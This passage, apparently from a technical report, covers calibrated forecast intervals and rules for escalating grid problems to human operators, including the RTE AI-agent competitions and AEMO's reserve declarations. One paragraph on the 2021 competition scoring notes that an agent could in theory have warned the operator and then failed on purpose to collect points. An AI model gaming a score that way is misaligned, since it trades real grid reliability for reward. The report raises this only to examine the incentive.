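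These figures are for the output of single solar farms, so they don't show that demand forecasts are as badly calibrated. Coverage before correction was 77.5% for ERCOT's total solar output, which is easier to predict because a cloud over one farm often coincides with sun over another. The figure for total output is therefore more relevant to an operator who balances the whole system, while the single-farm figures matter more to a controller that manages one farm or the line that serves it.

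Calibration can improve without wider intervals. Moradi and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to past errors from similar conditions, such as the same point between sunrise and sunset. For total solar output in SPP, a system in the central United States, it raised coverage from 81% to 91% and made the intervals about a quarter narrower. The original intervals were too wide at some hours and too narrow at others. The gain was smaller in Texas, where the researchers had no weather data for the method to use. The Texas intervals for total output still had to widen by about 12% to reach 90% coverage.

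The British study reached a similar result for wind. After correction, all six forecasting methods, though quite different from one another, had average coverage close to 90% at both farms, whether they forecast half an hour, three hours or a day ahead. Somers also used a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses. Correction maintained or improved this score in 30 of 36 comparisons and worsened it by less than 0.3% in the other six.

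### Right on average, wrong on the coldest days

A controller must act under specific conditions, where a forecast may be much less reliable than its average suggests. Suppose a demand forecast has a stated coverage of 90%, and its actual coverage is 92% on 355 days of the year and 20% on the ten coldest. Its average coverage is still 90%, because the easy days make up for the hard ones, but it fails on eight of the ten days when a shortage is most likely. Statisticians call this average marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is coverage under particular conditions, such as very cold days or the hour after sunset.

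The solar data contain this pattern. When Moradi and colleagues broke down coverage by hour, the methods that ignored conditions covered too few outcomes in the early morning and evening and too many around midday. The plain correction widened the intervals by nearly the same amount at every hour, although they were already too wide at noon. Their weighted method widened them in the morning and evening and often narrowed them at midday, which kept coverage close to the target all day. The city in the running example reaches its peak in the evening, so a controller there would gain little from intervals that are reliable only at noon.

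In the wind study, the intervals from several methods contained too many outcomes in light winds and too few in strong winds. Somers then calculated a separate correction for light, medium and strong forecast winds. Day-ahead coverage in strong forecast winds rose to between 87% and 92% for every method, and the intervals became 2–4% narrower overall. Across all periods of strong wind, the energy outside the intervals fell by more than 40%.

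The separate corrections depend on predicting the conditions correctly. In 16% of the periods that turned out to have strong winds, the weather forecast had predicted medium ones. Coverage in those periods was only about 55%, whether the intervals were uncorrected, corrected together or corrected by wind speed. A controller that uses the same weather forecast would get a narrow interval and no sign of the error, so it would continue operating as normal. In most of the misses in strong wind, the farms produced more than the upper end of the interval. This is less dangerous than a shortage, though a surplus can still overload a line.

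Rare conditions also provide few forecast errors. Engineers need at least 33 very cold evenings to set a 97% limit specifically for them. A region with three such evenings a year would need 11 years of data, and the oldest would come from before many homes had heat pumps. Engineers can widen the group to include all cold evenings, but most of the ranked errors then come from milder ones, and the limit may again hold on average but not on the coldest evenings. No statistical method can overcome this shortage of data, so an extra margin for extreme days has to come from engineering judgement or simulations of extreme weather.

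### Correcting the interval as errors arrive

Online conformal methods keep adjusting the interval during operation. A simple version for 90% coverage might add 90 megawatts to each side after a miss and subtract 10 after a hit, so the width is stable only when there is one miss for every nine hits. Over a long enough period, coverage approaches 90% even if the data change unexpectedly. The step size is a compromise, because small steps adapt slowly and large ones make the width swing from one forecast to the next.

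Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, proposed a method that sets the size of its steps automatically. They tested it on electricity demand in New South Wales, Australia, using a simple model that forecasts demand from its recent values, and also on share prices and artificial data. Their main analysis uses the share price of American Express, with a target of 95% coverage. The new method covered 93.2% of days, and its longest run of misses was four days. An older method had almost the same coverage, 92.0%, but at one point missed 15 days in a row.

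These run lengths describe a share price and may not carry over to demand, which follows daily and weekly cycles, but the lesson about averages does. If misses were independent and occurred 5% of the time, the chance of misses on all of any given four days would be 1 in 160,000, so even the better method's misses probably came in clusters. On a grid, a cluster could mean that demand stays above the interval at every step from 16:30 to 19:00. Reserve that could absorb one such error may run out after several in a row. An engineer choosing a method should ask for its longest run of misses as well as its coverage.

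The same experiment shows that a method can achieve coverage without being useful. One competing method covered 95.6% of days, but on at least a tenth of them its interval was infinitely wide. A controller that escalated whenever the interval extended beyond the reserve would call the operator on all of those days, regardless of grid conditions.

Online correction also works less well for forecasts further ahead, because each error becomes known later. In the British wind study, Somers picked the best adaptive method for each case with hindsight. This improved the combined score for width and misses by 3.5% on average half an hour ahead and by 1.2% at three hours. A day ahead, the adaptive methods did 1% worse than the ordinary correction. They are therefore better suited to a controller that adjusts batteries every few minutes than to one that decides today which power plants to start tomorrow.

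### When the pattern of demand changes

In spring 2020, governments closed workplaces and schools within days to slow the spread of COVID-19. Electricity demand fell in many countries, and on weekday mornings it rose later and more gradually than before. The relationship between demand and the usual forecast inputs, such as temperature, time and day of the week, had changed, so a model trained on earlier years would forecast too much demand. The inputs themselves were ordinary, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have flagged a mild Tuesday in April.

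The lockdowns were an easy case for two reasons. Forecasts that are too high leave an operator with surplus generation, which is usually less dangerous than a shortage. Everyone also knew that something had changed, so an operator who had read the news could have warned that the forecast was unreliable before the first error appeared. Such information makes it worthwhile for a controller to consult an operator.

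Large data centres cause the opposite error with less warning. One site can draw hundreds of megawatts, and its consumption depends more on computing work than on the weather or the time of day. That consumption can change within a minute, as in the British pilot described earlier. The grid operator may not know the owner's plans, and forecasting models have no past data from a newly opened site.

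Suppose a new data centre adds 300 megawatts to the city's evening demand, more than any error in the past 100 evenings. Engineers use those 100 evenings for a 90% conformal correction and replace the oldest with the newest every day. The correction is the 91st smallest error, so it would not reflect the new, larger errors until there were ten of them, and the forecast would miss on ten evenings in a row. The simple online method above would have added 360 megawatts after four misses. Advance notice from the data centre's owner would be better than either method, because both adjust only after a miss and an operator could face a shortage on the first evening.

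Kumar and colleagues added errors to the inputs of their simulated homes without changing the conformal correction. Coverage fell as the errors in household demand, solar output, prices and grid requests grew, so recent coverage is worth watching as a separate warning sign. If a forecast's 90% intervals missed on five of the last ten evenings, something has probably changed, even if tonight's interval is narrow. With a calibrated forecast and independent misses, five or more misses would occur in only about one in 600 ten-evening periods.

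### From an interval to a decision

To use an interval for escalation, a controller has to compare it with the reserve. In the earlier example, the threshold was a 3% risk of a shortage and the reserve was 800 megawatts, so the controller should call the operator when the 97th percentile of demand is more than 800 megawatts above the forecast. The upper end of a 90% interval is the wrong number to use because, if misses are equally common on both sides, it is the 95th percentile, which sets the threshold at 5% instead of 3%.

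Outcomes often fall outside a forecast interval more frequently on one side than the other, and the ordinary conformal correction controls only the total rate of misses. In the Danish simulation, the homes' offers of power were allowed to exceed what was available on at most 10% of days. Two of the corrected methods achieved their intended 80% coverage, which would leave 10% of outcomes below the interval and 10% above it if misses were evenly split. But offers based on the lower ends of their intervals were too high on 11.1% and 11.6% of days. A grid controller should separately calibrate the end of the interval where misses lead to a shortage.

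Even a well-calibrated interval may be more cautious than the decision requires. Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations*, simulated the scheduling of reserve 15 minutes ahead on a small grid with two wind farms and a larger one with four. They chose a set of possible wind outputs and scheduled enough reserve to handle every output in the set without overloading a line. When they calibrated the set for coverage in the usual way, the schedules exceeded the reliability target by an average of 11.5 percentage points on the small grid and 13.5 on the larger one.

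The reason is that many outcomes outside the set do no harm. One farm may produce much less than expected while another produces more, or a line may have spare capacity. The researchers therefore shrank the set until the share of periods with an actual reserve shortage or overloaded line matched the target. Reliability was then only about three points above the target on both grids, and costs were lower, although the sets covered far fewer outcomes than a coverage target would require. This method has no formal guarantee, because changing the set also changes the schedule, which can make a harmless error harmful. On the larger grid, one of the four versions fell short of the stricter targets by about 1.8 points. Still, the result suggests that a controller should escalate according to the risk of a shortage or overload, since calling an operator every time an output leaves its interval would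 often be unnecessary.

Calibration also affected profit in the Danish study. Offers based on the network's average prediction lost money after penalties, while the two methods with 80% coverage earned about 69% of the profit possible with perfect foresight. These results and the reserve simulations are evidence that better intervals can improve automated decisions, at least when the simulated conditions resemble those used for calibration.

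None of these experiments included an operator, so they don't show whether calling one improves decisions. They didn't measure how often she would have been wrong, how much time she would have needed or what the call would have cost. Even forecast intervals with perfect coverage could trigger a call at 16:55 about a gas plant that needs its order by 17:00. To test whether calling an operator based on a forecast interval improves decisions, researchers would have to run the same evenings with and without the calls and compare the shortages, the needless interventions and the operator's workload.

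## Simulated grids in which AI agents call the operator

On a simulated grid, researchers can let a controller fail thousands of times and check whether it called for help beforehand. The French grid operator RTE has organised public competitions called "Learning to run a power network". Each team submits an agent, an AI controller that runs a simulated grid by itself. In 2021 the organisers added the task of warning a human operator when the agent was likely to fail. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) give the fullest account of that edition in *Learning to run a power network with trust*.

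The organisers expected human operators to stay in charge for the foreseeable future, and argued that an operator can trust an imperfect agent if she knows when to take over from it. They asked for active warnings because an operator would have to keep watching an agent that only showed its confidence next to every action.

### The grid and the attention budget

The grid was about a third of a standard test network with 118 substations, and renewable sources supplied up to 20% of its energy. Each of the 24 test scenarios covered one week in five-minute steps. An agent received the state of the whole grid and could change how lines connect and adjust the output of power plants. It could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and simulate an action's immediate effect before using it. It had no exact information about future demand and generation, or about when a line would fail.

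A program called the opponent imitated contingencies by disconnecting one of ten lines about once a day, at random times and for two to eight hours. It chose heavily loaded lines more often. A line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically. The scenario ended in failure as soon as any customers lost power.

The competition's alarms were alerts, since the agent kept acting after sending one. With each alarm, the agent had to specify which of three grid areas the trouble would come from.

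An attention budget limited the number of alarms. Each alarm used 1 point, and an agent with less than 1 point could not send one. The budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3. With a full budget, an agent could send three alarms in quick succession, but then had to wait 16 hours for the next. The budget discouraged constant calls, but an agent that failed without warning received a heavy penalty.

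### How the organisers scored an alarm

An alarm counted only if the agent sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. The organisers considered later alarms useless because an operator needs time to study the problem, and they considered earlier alarms not selective enough. They set the ideal at 35 minutes.

An agent that got through the week received 100 points for its alarms, however many it sent. One that failed without a valid alarm lost 200 points. A valid alarm before a failure earned up to 100 points, depending on its timing, but an agent that named the wrong area lost a third of those points. If an agent sent several valid alarms, only the best one counted.

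The published formula for timing appears to be wrong. Both the preprint by Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) and the journal version print a linear penalty, 100 × (1 − d/25), where d is the number of minutes between the alarm and the ideal time. But the results in both versions fit a squared penalty, 100 × (1 − (d/25)²). For example, an alarm 45 minutes before the failure is 10 minutes from the ideal. If it names the wrong area, the squared formula gives

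100 × (1 − (10/25)²) × 2/3 = 56

This is the score in the results, whereas the linear formula gives 40. The other scores for alarms in the wrong area show the same pattern:

| Minutes before failure | Linear formula | Squared formula | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13.3 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 35 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 40 | 53.3 | 64 | 64 |
| 45 | 40 | 56 | 56 |

The source code of Grid2Op, the open-source simulator behind the competition, also squares an alarm's distance from the ideal time in a reward for training agents, although that reward halves the points for a wrong area. The organisers therefore almost certainly used the squared formula. It is more lenient, since an alarm 10 minutes from the ideal time loses 16% of its points instead of 40%.

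Alarms made up 30% of the total score, and the cost of operating the grid made up the other 70%. In slides about the competition, Marot (2022) gives the range of the operating score as −100 to 100. Because a perfect alarm before a failure earned the same 100 alarm points as surviving the week, an agent could in theory have warned the operator and then failed on purpose. Marot and colleagues saw no sign of this in the failures of the two best agents.

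### What the two best agents did

The competition attracted 100 participants. The winning agent, xd_silly, scored 57 points and the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, scored 48. Alarms account for about six points of the gap. Both agents kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios and failed in the other eight. The winner gave a valid alarm in five of its failures and the runner-up in four. The winner also called the operator less often, 0.63 times a day compared with 0.78.

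The winning agent called the operator only when it found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload. It used a neural network to predict how actions would change the spare capacity on the lines, and searched these predictions for promising sequences of up to four actions. It then simulated the most promising ones. The agent left at least 15 minutes between calls.

The runner-up chose its actions from a database of effective ones and did not plan ahead. Its alarm rule checked for overloaded and disconnected lines and left at least 25 minutes between alarms. A learned model also scored how appropriate an alarm would be, and the agent could send one if the score was above 70%. In validation runs, adding this model to the rules raised the alarm score by a few points. The model's score measures how appropriate an alarm is, not how likely a failure is, so the 70% threshold can't be compared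 directly with the thresholds from decision theory.

In one January scenario, the runner-up made a long series of changes to the grid before failing on the third day. It sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure, too early to count, and then ran out of budget. The winner got past the same point with four actions and kept the grid running until about an hour and a half before the end of the week. It still had enough budget to send an alarm 20 minutes before it failed.

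Over the whole test, the runner-up spent 10% of the time with too little budget to send an alarm, compared with 1.5% for the winner. The runner-up ran out because it sent its alarms in bursts, even though it used only about half of the 1.5 alarms a day that the budget allowed. Marot and colleagues concluded that neither agent took enough account of the budget. In two other scenarios, both agents sent their last alarm close to the ideal time partly because they had no budget left for another.

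The two agents had seven failures without a valid alarm. In six of them, the best alarm came exactly 10 minutes before the failure, five minutes too late to count. Many of these failures followed the loss of a high-voltage line. Since an overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes, an agent that waits for an overload before calling has little time to spare.

The agents were worse at locating the trouble. Only one of their nine valid alarms before failures received full marks for the area, although there were only three areas to choose from. An operator who responded to the other eight could have spent part of her 35 minutes studying the wrong part of the grid.

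Most alarms were not followed by a failure. The winner ran the grid for about 132 days and the runner-up for about 136, counting the weeks they completed and the time before each failure. At their average alarm rates, they would have sent roughly 83 and 106 alarms. If one valid alarm preceded each failure that they predicted, only about 6% of the winner's alarms and 4% of the runner-up's gave useful warning of a failure. Some of the others probably came when the grid was in real trouble but the agent recovered, though they would still have interrupted the operator. The scoring did not penalise alarms that weren't followed by a failure unless they used up budget that the agent needed later.

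### Why a better controller's failures are harder to foresee

Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules. One rule sent an alarm when a line was out of service and there was also an overload. They applied it to an agent that never acts and to a capable agent that simulates many actions before choosing one. Both agents failed in all 24 test scenarios. The rule gave a successful alarm for 14 of the inactive agent's failures, but for only 10 of the capable agent's.

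The researchers then improved the rule by having it simulate the loss of each line that the opponent could attack, one at a time. It sent an alarm if a loss would cause a severe overload and there had been no recent alarm. Successful alarms rose from 14 to 21 for the agent that did nothing, but only from 10 to 13 for the capable one.

If a line is out, another is overloaded and no one does anything, the grid will almost certainly fail, so an alarm rule can predict the failure from the state of the grid alone. But a capable agent can often fix the same overload, and a rule that ignores this sends needless alarms and uses up the alarm budget. The failures that remain are those the agent could not fix, often because they were complicated or began suddenly. To predict them, the rule must be based on what the agent will do next as well as the state of the grid.

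*Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for this from a much larger set of failures. The researchers ran three agents through 1,662 week-long scenarios, ten times each, on the full 118-substation grid. An agent that did nothing failed in 99% of its runs, while two capable agents failed in about 70%. They then sorted almost 40,000 failures into five groups, mainly by the state of the grid five minutes before the collapse.

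In 56% of the failures of the agent that did nothing, several lines were disconnected and the most heavily loaded line averaged 143% of its capacity. Only 12% of the capable agents' failures were in this group. About 60% were in a group where many substations had new connections, mostly because of the agents' own earlier actions. In that group, the most heavily loaded line averaged only 103% of its capacity, and fewer than one line was disconnected on average. A rule that checks for overloads and disconnected lines would have detected few signs of trouble there, even five minutes before a collapse.

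Lehna and colleagues then trained a model to predict failures from the full state of the grid and the type of agent in charge. It distinguished situations that led to failure from those that did not in 87% of cases, including in scenarios from a separate validation set. It was less certain further ahead, and 25 minutes before a failure it still gave the grid a 38% chance of survival on average. The researchers thought this was early enough to alert an operator in time, but it is ten minutes later than the competition's ideal.

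The 87% accuracy would also be less impressive in normal operation, because half of the test situations came from just before a failure. If the model is equally accurate for failures and survivals, and one in 100 tense situations leads to a failure, only about one alert in 16 would be correct.

About a tenth of all failures in the simulated grid began when the opponent disconnected one particular line. The remaining lines could not carry enough power to the customers it had served, and the grid collapsed in less than 15 minutes whatever the agent did. Lehna and colleagues suggest letting agents shed load. A real operator already has that authority, but the controller would have to call her before the line fails because there is too little time afterwards.

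### Alerts before an outage

The 2023 competition was better suited to this problem. An agent had to alert the operator if it expected that it could not cope with an outage in the next hour, and it no longer had to predict when it would fail. This is closer to how engineers already plan for contingencies, since they cannot predict when a particular line will fail but can simulate what would happen if it did.

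Grid2Op's source code includes a reward for training agents to alert the operator. If a line fails and the agent keeps the grid running for the next hour, it gains 1 point if it had sent no alert and loses 1 if it had. If the grid fails within the hour, the agent gains 2 points if it had sent an alert and loses 10 if it had not.

These values imply an escalation threshold. Let p be the probability that the grid will fail within an hour of the outage. An alert then earns 2p − (1 − p) on average, and silence earns (1 − p) − 10p. The alert is better when

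3p − 1 > 1 − 11p

which means that p must be greater than 1/7, or about 14%. Unlike the 2021 scoring, this reward makes every needless alert before an outage costly, whether or not the agent has called recently. These are the simulator's default values, and the official score may have used others.

The grid was also larger and more realistic than in 2021. It had 186 lines, batteries and the mix of power plants that planners expect in France in 2035. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winner, Artelys, reports that Artelys scored 61 for its alerts, while the agents in second and third place scored 49 and 47.

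The alerts decided the competition. Artelys's agent won because it was better at recognising which outages it could not handle, which is a separate skill from handling them. The published totals fit a weighting of 60% for operating the grid, 15% for using renewable energy and 25% for alerts. Without the alerts, the agent in second place would have won by about 69 points to 66, because it was slightly better at operating the grid and much better at using renewable energy.

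Artelys does not report how many alerts its agent sent or how many were needless, so it is hard to tell from the score of 61 how often the agent would interrupt an operator. The company also tested its agent on a more realistic simulator, where its combined score for operation and renewable energy fell by 7% and partly recovered after retraining, but that test left out the alerts. An agent is more likely to fail on an unfamiliar grid, so it is important to know whether its alerts are still reliable there.

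Some of this work has since moved into software that grid operators can try. AINETUS is an open-source assistant for grid control rooms from AI4REALNET, a European research project that also helped fund the study by Lehna and colleagues. Bessa, the project's coordinator, says in the presentation *AINETUS* that the assistant's alarm functions predict when an AI agent will fail and estimate the uncertainty of its decisions. A separate interface shows the operator risk notifications and suggested actions. The developers planned to combine the components on a computer at RTE in April 2026 and to release further versions until March 2027.

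Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that AINETUS also calls the operator when limited data prevent it from working fully autonomously. This could be useful on a real grid, where a sensor may be broken or a measurement outdated. The competitions left this problem out by giving their agents complete and accurate data about the whole grid. Developers consider such alarms worth building, but neither Bessa nor Enlit World reports how often they are correct, so AINETUS is not yet evidence that they work.

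Other research tries to prevent failures without calling the operator. The safety shield that Malik tested automatically blocks dangerous actions, and the controller also ran a large transmission grid that was not in its training data. Such a controller may still need an alarm, because if it eliminates the simple failures, the remaining ones will probably be the hardest to predict.

### When many operators use AI

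The competitions put one agent in charge of a whole grid. The RAND simulations mentioned earlier, in which performance fell as more operators used AI, had many decision-makers on the same grid. A working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, gives the details.

The "operators" in this model are companies that generate power and companies that buy it on behalf of many customers, not control-room staff. At each turn, one randomly chosen company can change how much power it supplies or uses. It usually chooses an option that is good for itself, but occasionally makes a poor choice. A company with AI can choose any possible amount, while one without AI can only change its current amount slightly.

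The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each level of AI use. When few companies had AI, the grid's overall performance improved and mostly stayed high. As more companies used it, more simulations fell into a much worse state that was difficult to leave. When a company with AI chose poorly, the change it made could be so large that the next companies often could not correct it. Companies without AI also made mistakes, but these were small enough for others to correct.

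In its plain-language summary, RAND instead attributes the result to confusion among the operators without AI, but the model does not represent understanding. Companies without AI had trouble responding because the rules allowed them only small changes, so the result is evidence about the danger of large, uncoordinated moves.

The decline is also specific to one use of AI. The researchers tested three other advantages, namely faster decisions, more reliable communication and a better chance of picking the best option, and none caused a similar decline. They could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on, and their version has no overloaded lines or cascading failures. They describe the findings as suggestive.

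Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight or limits on what AI can do. Their simulations partly support limits, since performance was stable when every company could make only small changes, though it was lower than in the best runs with a few AI users. The simulations don't directly support oversight, because no one in the model supervises anything. Requiring an agent to request approval for unusually large changes would combine the two ideas. The agent could make small adjustments by itself, and the operator would have time to check with her neighbours before a big one.

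### What happens after the alarm

No human took part in any of these simulations. In the competitions, an agent that raised an alarm got no help. It carried on, the grid failed as it would have without the alarm, and the organisers awarded points for the warning because they assumed an operator would have benefited from it.

In the 2021 alarm score, a perfect alarm before a failure earned 100 points, the same as no failure, while a failure without a valid alarm lost 200. This scoring generously assumed that an operator who received a perfect alarm could always save the grid. If she could save it only half the time, a perfect alarm would be worth only half of the 300-point difference between those outcomes, and an agent trained on the original score would be too willing to rely on her.

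The attention budget is also a simplification. It limits how often an agent can call, but every alarm uses the same amount of the budget, whether it is true or false and whether the operator is having a quiet night or already dealing with another outage. False alarms also do not make the operator less likely to respond next time. The organisers chose the numbers to make the competition workable, so the budget is not a measured limit on human attention.

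The results depend heavily on how quickly an operator can respond. The organisers chose 35 minutes as the ideal warning time but said they might adjust it in future competitions. If they had accepted alarms as late as five minutes before a failure, instead of ten, the winner would have given valid alarms in all eight of its failures rather than five, and the runner-up in seven rather than four. If an operator needs at least 20 minutes to understand the problem and act, the runner-up's count falls from four to three, and one of the winner's five alarms leaves only just enough time.

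## Escalation rules in force

Grid operators have written rules for when a worrying forecast must reach people. A badly chosen number in these rules can lead to a blackout or a large bill, whereas the grid competitions could set their attention budget and alarm window freely because no real customers depended on them. Australia's rule is the most useful to study because its triggers rise and fall with the measured uncertainty of the forecast. Operators elsewhere often rely on fixed triggers or buy extra reserve in advance. In buildings, the first safeguard is often simpler control software rather than a person.

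### Three levels of warning in Australia

The Australian Energy Market Operator, AEMO, balances supply and demand in the country's eastern and southern states. When a region may run short of power, AEMO declares a "lack of reserve" at one of three levels. AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) define them by what would have to go wrong before customers lost power:

- Level 1: the region's two largest contingencies, one after the other, would lead to load shedding.
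- Level 2: the largest contingency alone would lead to load shedding.
- Level 3: AEMO is already shedding load, or it forecasts that reserve will fall to zero or below.

Software forecasts each region's reserve for every half hour of roughly the next week, and AEMO publishes these forecasts next to the triggers for levels 1 and 2. AEMO can therefore declare a level for the present or for an evening several days away. A declaration is an alert, and the market and its software keep running while people decide whether to step in.

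Staff may overrule the software and decide against a declaration if the forecast is clearly wrong because of a software fault, or if normal market processes will soon resolve the shortfall. They must then publish a notice explaining why. This lets staff stop a false alert before it reaches hundreds of companies, but they could also dismiss a true one.

The levels also indicate how strongly AEMO is likely to respond. According to *Rule Determination* by the AEMC, the commission that writes Australia's electricity rules, AEMO usually starts by publishing a notice so that power companies can offer more generation and customers can use less. In an extreme case, it uses its powers to intervene. AEMO's *New South Wales power system event 4 January 2020* (2020) describes controlled load shedding as the last resort.

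AEMO used these levels during a hot week in November 2024. It had forecast level 3 for New South Wales on Wednesday 27 November. Two days before, it lowered the forecast to level 2, largely because planned outages on transmission lines were cancelled, according to AEMO's *Media statement (5pm)* (2024). On the Wednesday, the level 2 forecast led AEMO to sign eighteen short-notice reserve contracts with companies including the steelmaker BlueScope, as AEMO's *Reliability and Emergency Reserve Trader (RERT) contracted on Wednesday 27 November 2024* (2024) records. When level 2 conditions actually occurred, AEMO activated reserves, according to its *Estimated payments and volumes for RERT activation on 27 November 2024* (2024). The early warning was useful because there was still time to postpone maintenance and sign contracts.

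### How uncertainty moves the trigger

Until 2018 the triggers depended only on contingencies. If the largest power station in a region supplied 700 megawatts, AEMO needed 700 megawatts of reserve to avoid level 2, however uncertain the forecast was. The AEMC concluded that this approach was no longer fit for purpose.

AEMO now also estimates how wrong its forecast could be. It adds up the region's available power plants, its expected wind and solar output and the power it could import, and subtracts demand. The result is the forecast surplus. The error in this surplus is the forecast value minus the actual one, so a positive error means the region has less to spare than AEMO expected. The "forecast uncertainty measure" is the number of megawatts that this error should stay below with 95% confidence. The triggers are then:

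level 2 trigger = the larger of the biggest contingency and the uncertainty measure

level 1 trigger = the larger of the two biggest contingencies combined and the uncertainty measure

An illustration in AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2018), the first version of the rule, has a biggest contingency of 700 megawatts and a combined figure of 1,100 for the biggest two. As the uncertainty measure grows, the triggers change as follows:

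| Uncertainty measure (MW) | Level 2 trigger (MW) | Level 1 trigger (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 700 | 1,100 |
| 700 | 700 | 1,100 |
| 900 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 1,450 | 1,450 | 1,450 |

Suppose the forecast reserve for tomorrow evening is 1,000 megawatts. AEMO declares level 1 if the uncertainty measure is 250 or 900, and level 2 if it is 1,200. The level rises because confidence in the forecast is lower, even though the forecast is the same and no power station has failed.

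The table also shows that the two triggers are equal once the measure exceeds 1,100 megawatts, so a region that drops below them goes straight to level 2. As a side effect, level 1 gives no mild early warning on the most uncertain days, when one might help most.

Taking the larger of the two numbers is simpler than adding them, but it doesn't allow for a station loss and a forecast error happening together. If the measure is 650 megawatts and the forecast reserve is 720, level 2 is not declared. Losing the 700-megawatt station would leave 20 megawatts, which even a small forecast error would use up. Level 1 covers this case, since 720 is well below 1,100, but it brings a weaker response.

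The design follows two lessons from the statistical studies. It measures the error in the surplus, which determines whether customers lose power, rather than in demand alone, and it uses only the side of the error distribution that leads to a shortage. However, a network limit that forces Tasmania to export power can produce large false errors in the surplus, so AEMO leaves imports out of the calculation there.

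### Limits on the uncertainty measure

AEMO applies the measure only to the next 72 hours. For later periods it sets the measure to zero and relies on contingencies alone, even though forecasts are generally less accurate further ahead. In the example above, an evening four days away with a forecast reserve of 1,000 megawatts is at level 1. Once that evening is within 72 hours, a measure of 1,200 megawatts moves it to level 2, even if the weather and the power plants haven't changed. A company that watches the notices could easily mistake this for bad news about supply.

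AEMO also caps the measure, in case faulty software produces an absurd value. For New South Wales, the cap rises from 759 megawatts half an hour ahead to 2,652 megawatts three days ahead. A second limit applies to how much the value for a given half hour can change from one calculation to the next. For forecasts up to six hours ahead in New South Wales, the value can fall by at most 142 megawatts at a time but rise by at most 19.

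This protects the market from sudden false alerts, but it also delays true ones. If an approaching storm raised the model's estimate by 300 megawatts, the published measure would rise by only 114 megawatts over six half-hourly calculations. The asymmetry runs in an odd direction for a warning system, because a late alert usually does more harm than a needless one.

### What 95% confidence implies about costs

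The guidelines require AEMO to balance the risk of failing to act because its forecast was wrong, which leaves customers without power, against the risk of setting the confidence level too high and declaring shortages that never come. The guidelines describe this balance only in words, but it can be expressed using decision theory's threshold for acting on an uncertain warning, F/(B + F), where B is the benefit of acting in time and F is the loss from a false alarm.

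When the uncertainty measure sets the trigger, 95% confidence means that AEMO declares a level once the risk of running out of reserve exceeds 5%. That threshold is right if B is 19 times F. In 2018 AEMO used 98% for forecasts up to 15 hours ahead, which corresponds to a ratio of 49. It used 97% up to 18 hours, 96% up to 21 hours and 95% beyond that. By 2024 it used 95% at every horizon, which made the rule less cautious for forecasts up to 21 hours ahead and left it unchanged for longer ones.

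One argument for the older arrangement is that a declaration several hours ahead still leaves time to act and rests on a fairly good forecast, while three days ahead AEMO can often wait for a better one. But a short-notice declaration is more likely to lead directly to expensive emergency reserves, so a false one costs more. Settling the matter would require estimating the ratio separately for each horizon.

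### A new model for the same measure

The original model was a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables, which AEMO trained on forecasts from July 2011 to August 2017. It used the temperature forecast, the wind forecast and the latest error in forecast demand to estimate the likely size of the error in the surplus. To find the measure, the software added up the probabilities from the smallest error upwards until they passed the confidence level. AEMO also tried the electricity price as an input but dropped it because it made little difference.

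In June 2024 AEMO replaced the network with quantile regression, which predicts the chosen percentile of the error directly. It did so mainly to reduce the risk of relying on an outside company's software, which the old model ran on. AEMO's draft report on the change, *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024), proposed a model that AEMO could build and run itself.

By then the inputs also included forecast sunshine and the current mix of coal, gas and hydroelectric generation. The new model added the date and time. Its estimates of uncertainty are lower at night than during the day, and the average estimate starts to fall at about 18:00 as solar power fades.

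AEMO tested both models on 2023 by counting the days on which the uncertainty measure would have triggered a forecast of level 2. The counts were the same in Victoria and Tasmania. The new model had eight fewer such days in New South Wales, five fewer in South Australia and one fewer in Queensland.

These are net differences. The draft report lists 24 disagreements, each for one region on one day. The old model alone would have triggered level 2 in 19 of them, and the new model alone in five. In 14 cases, the models disagreed only in forecasts at least 48 hours ahead. They disagreed in forecasts less than a day ahead in only two cases, both in South Australia, and the new model gave the alert both times.

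AEMO reasonably took this as evidence that the change would make no material difference. It is weaker evidence that the new model is better, because the test measures how often the two models agree, not whether either is calibrated. The draft report calls the lower evening values more accurate, but an average that falls after sunset shows only that the model has learned a plausible pattern.

AEMO retrains the model every three months, typically on the last five years of data. This keeps it fairly current, but errors caused by a large new data centre would at first be only a small part of that data. The latest demand error helps guard against this, because the model can raise its estimate the same day if demand is already running above forecast, as at 16:30 in the city example.

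### The dispute over false alarms

Three organisations responded to the proposal: Shell Energy, the Clean Energy Council and the Energy Users Association of Australia. None objected to the new model, but all three wanted it to reflect the seasons as well as the time of day and asked AEMO to lower the confidence level from 95% to 50%. They argued that 95% causes too many false declarations, which can lead AEMO to prepare or activate costly emergency reserves. They also pointed out that other market forecasts use a 50% level, which gives equal weight to errors in both directions.

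In the final report, also titled *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024), AEMO responded to the point about seasons by explaining that the new input already contained the date. It renamed the input from "time-of-day" to "timestamp" and published a chart showing more midday uncertainty in summer than in winter. AEMO did not change the confidence level. It replied that the consultation was meant to reduce the software risk urgently, and that it would invite views on the confidence level in a later review.

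A 50% level would have reduced false alarms, but it would also in effect have returned AEMO to the triggers that the AEMC had judged unfit. If the forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, the error at the 50% level is about zero, so the uncertainty measure would almost never exceed the largest contingency.

The contingency trigger would remain, which limits the risk of the request. The 2018 guidelines give 300 megawatts as a typical uncertainty measure for a daytime forecast six hours ahead, at 98% confidence. A 700-megawatt trigger easily covers an error of that size. The uncertainty measure matters mainly on unusual days and for forecasts further ahead, so a lower confidence level would mainly remove declarations in those cases.

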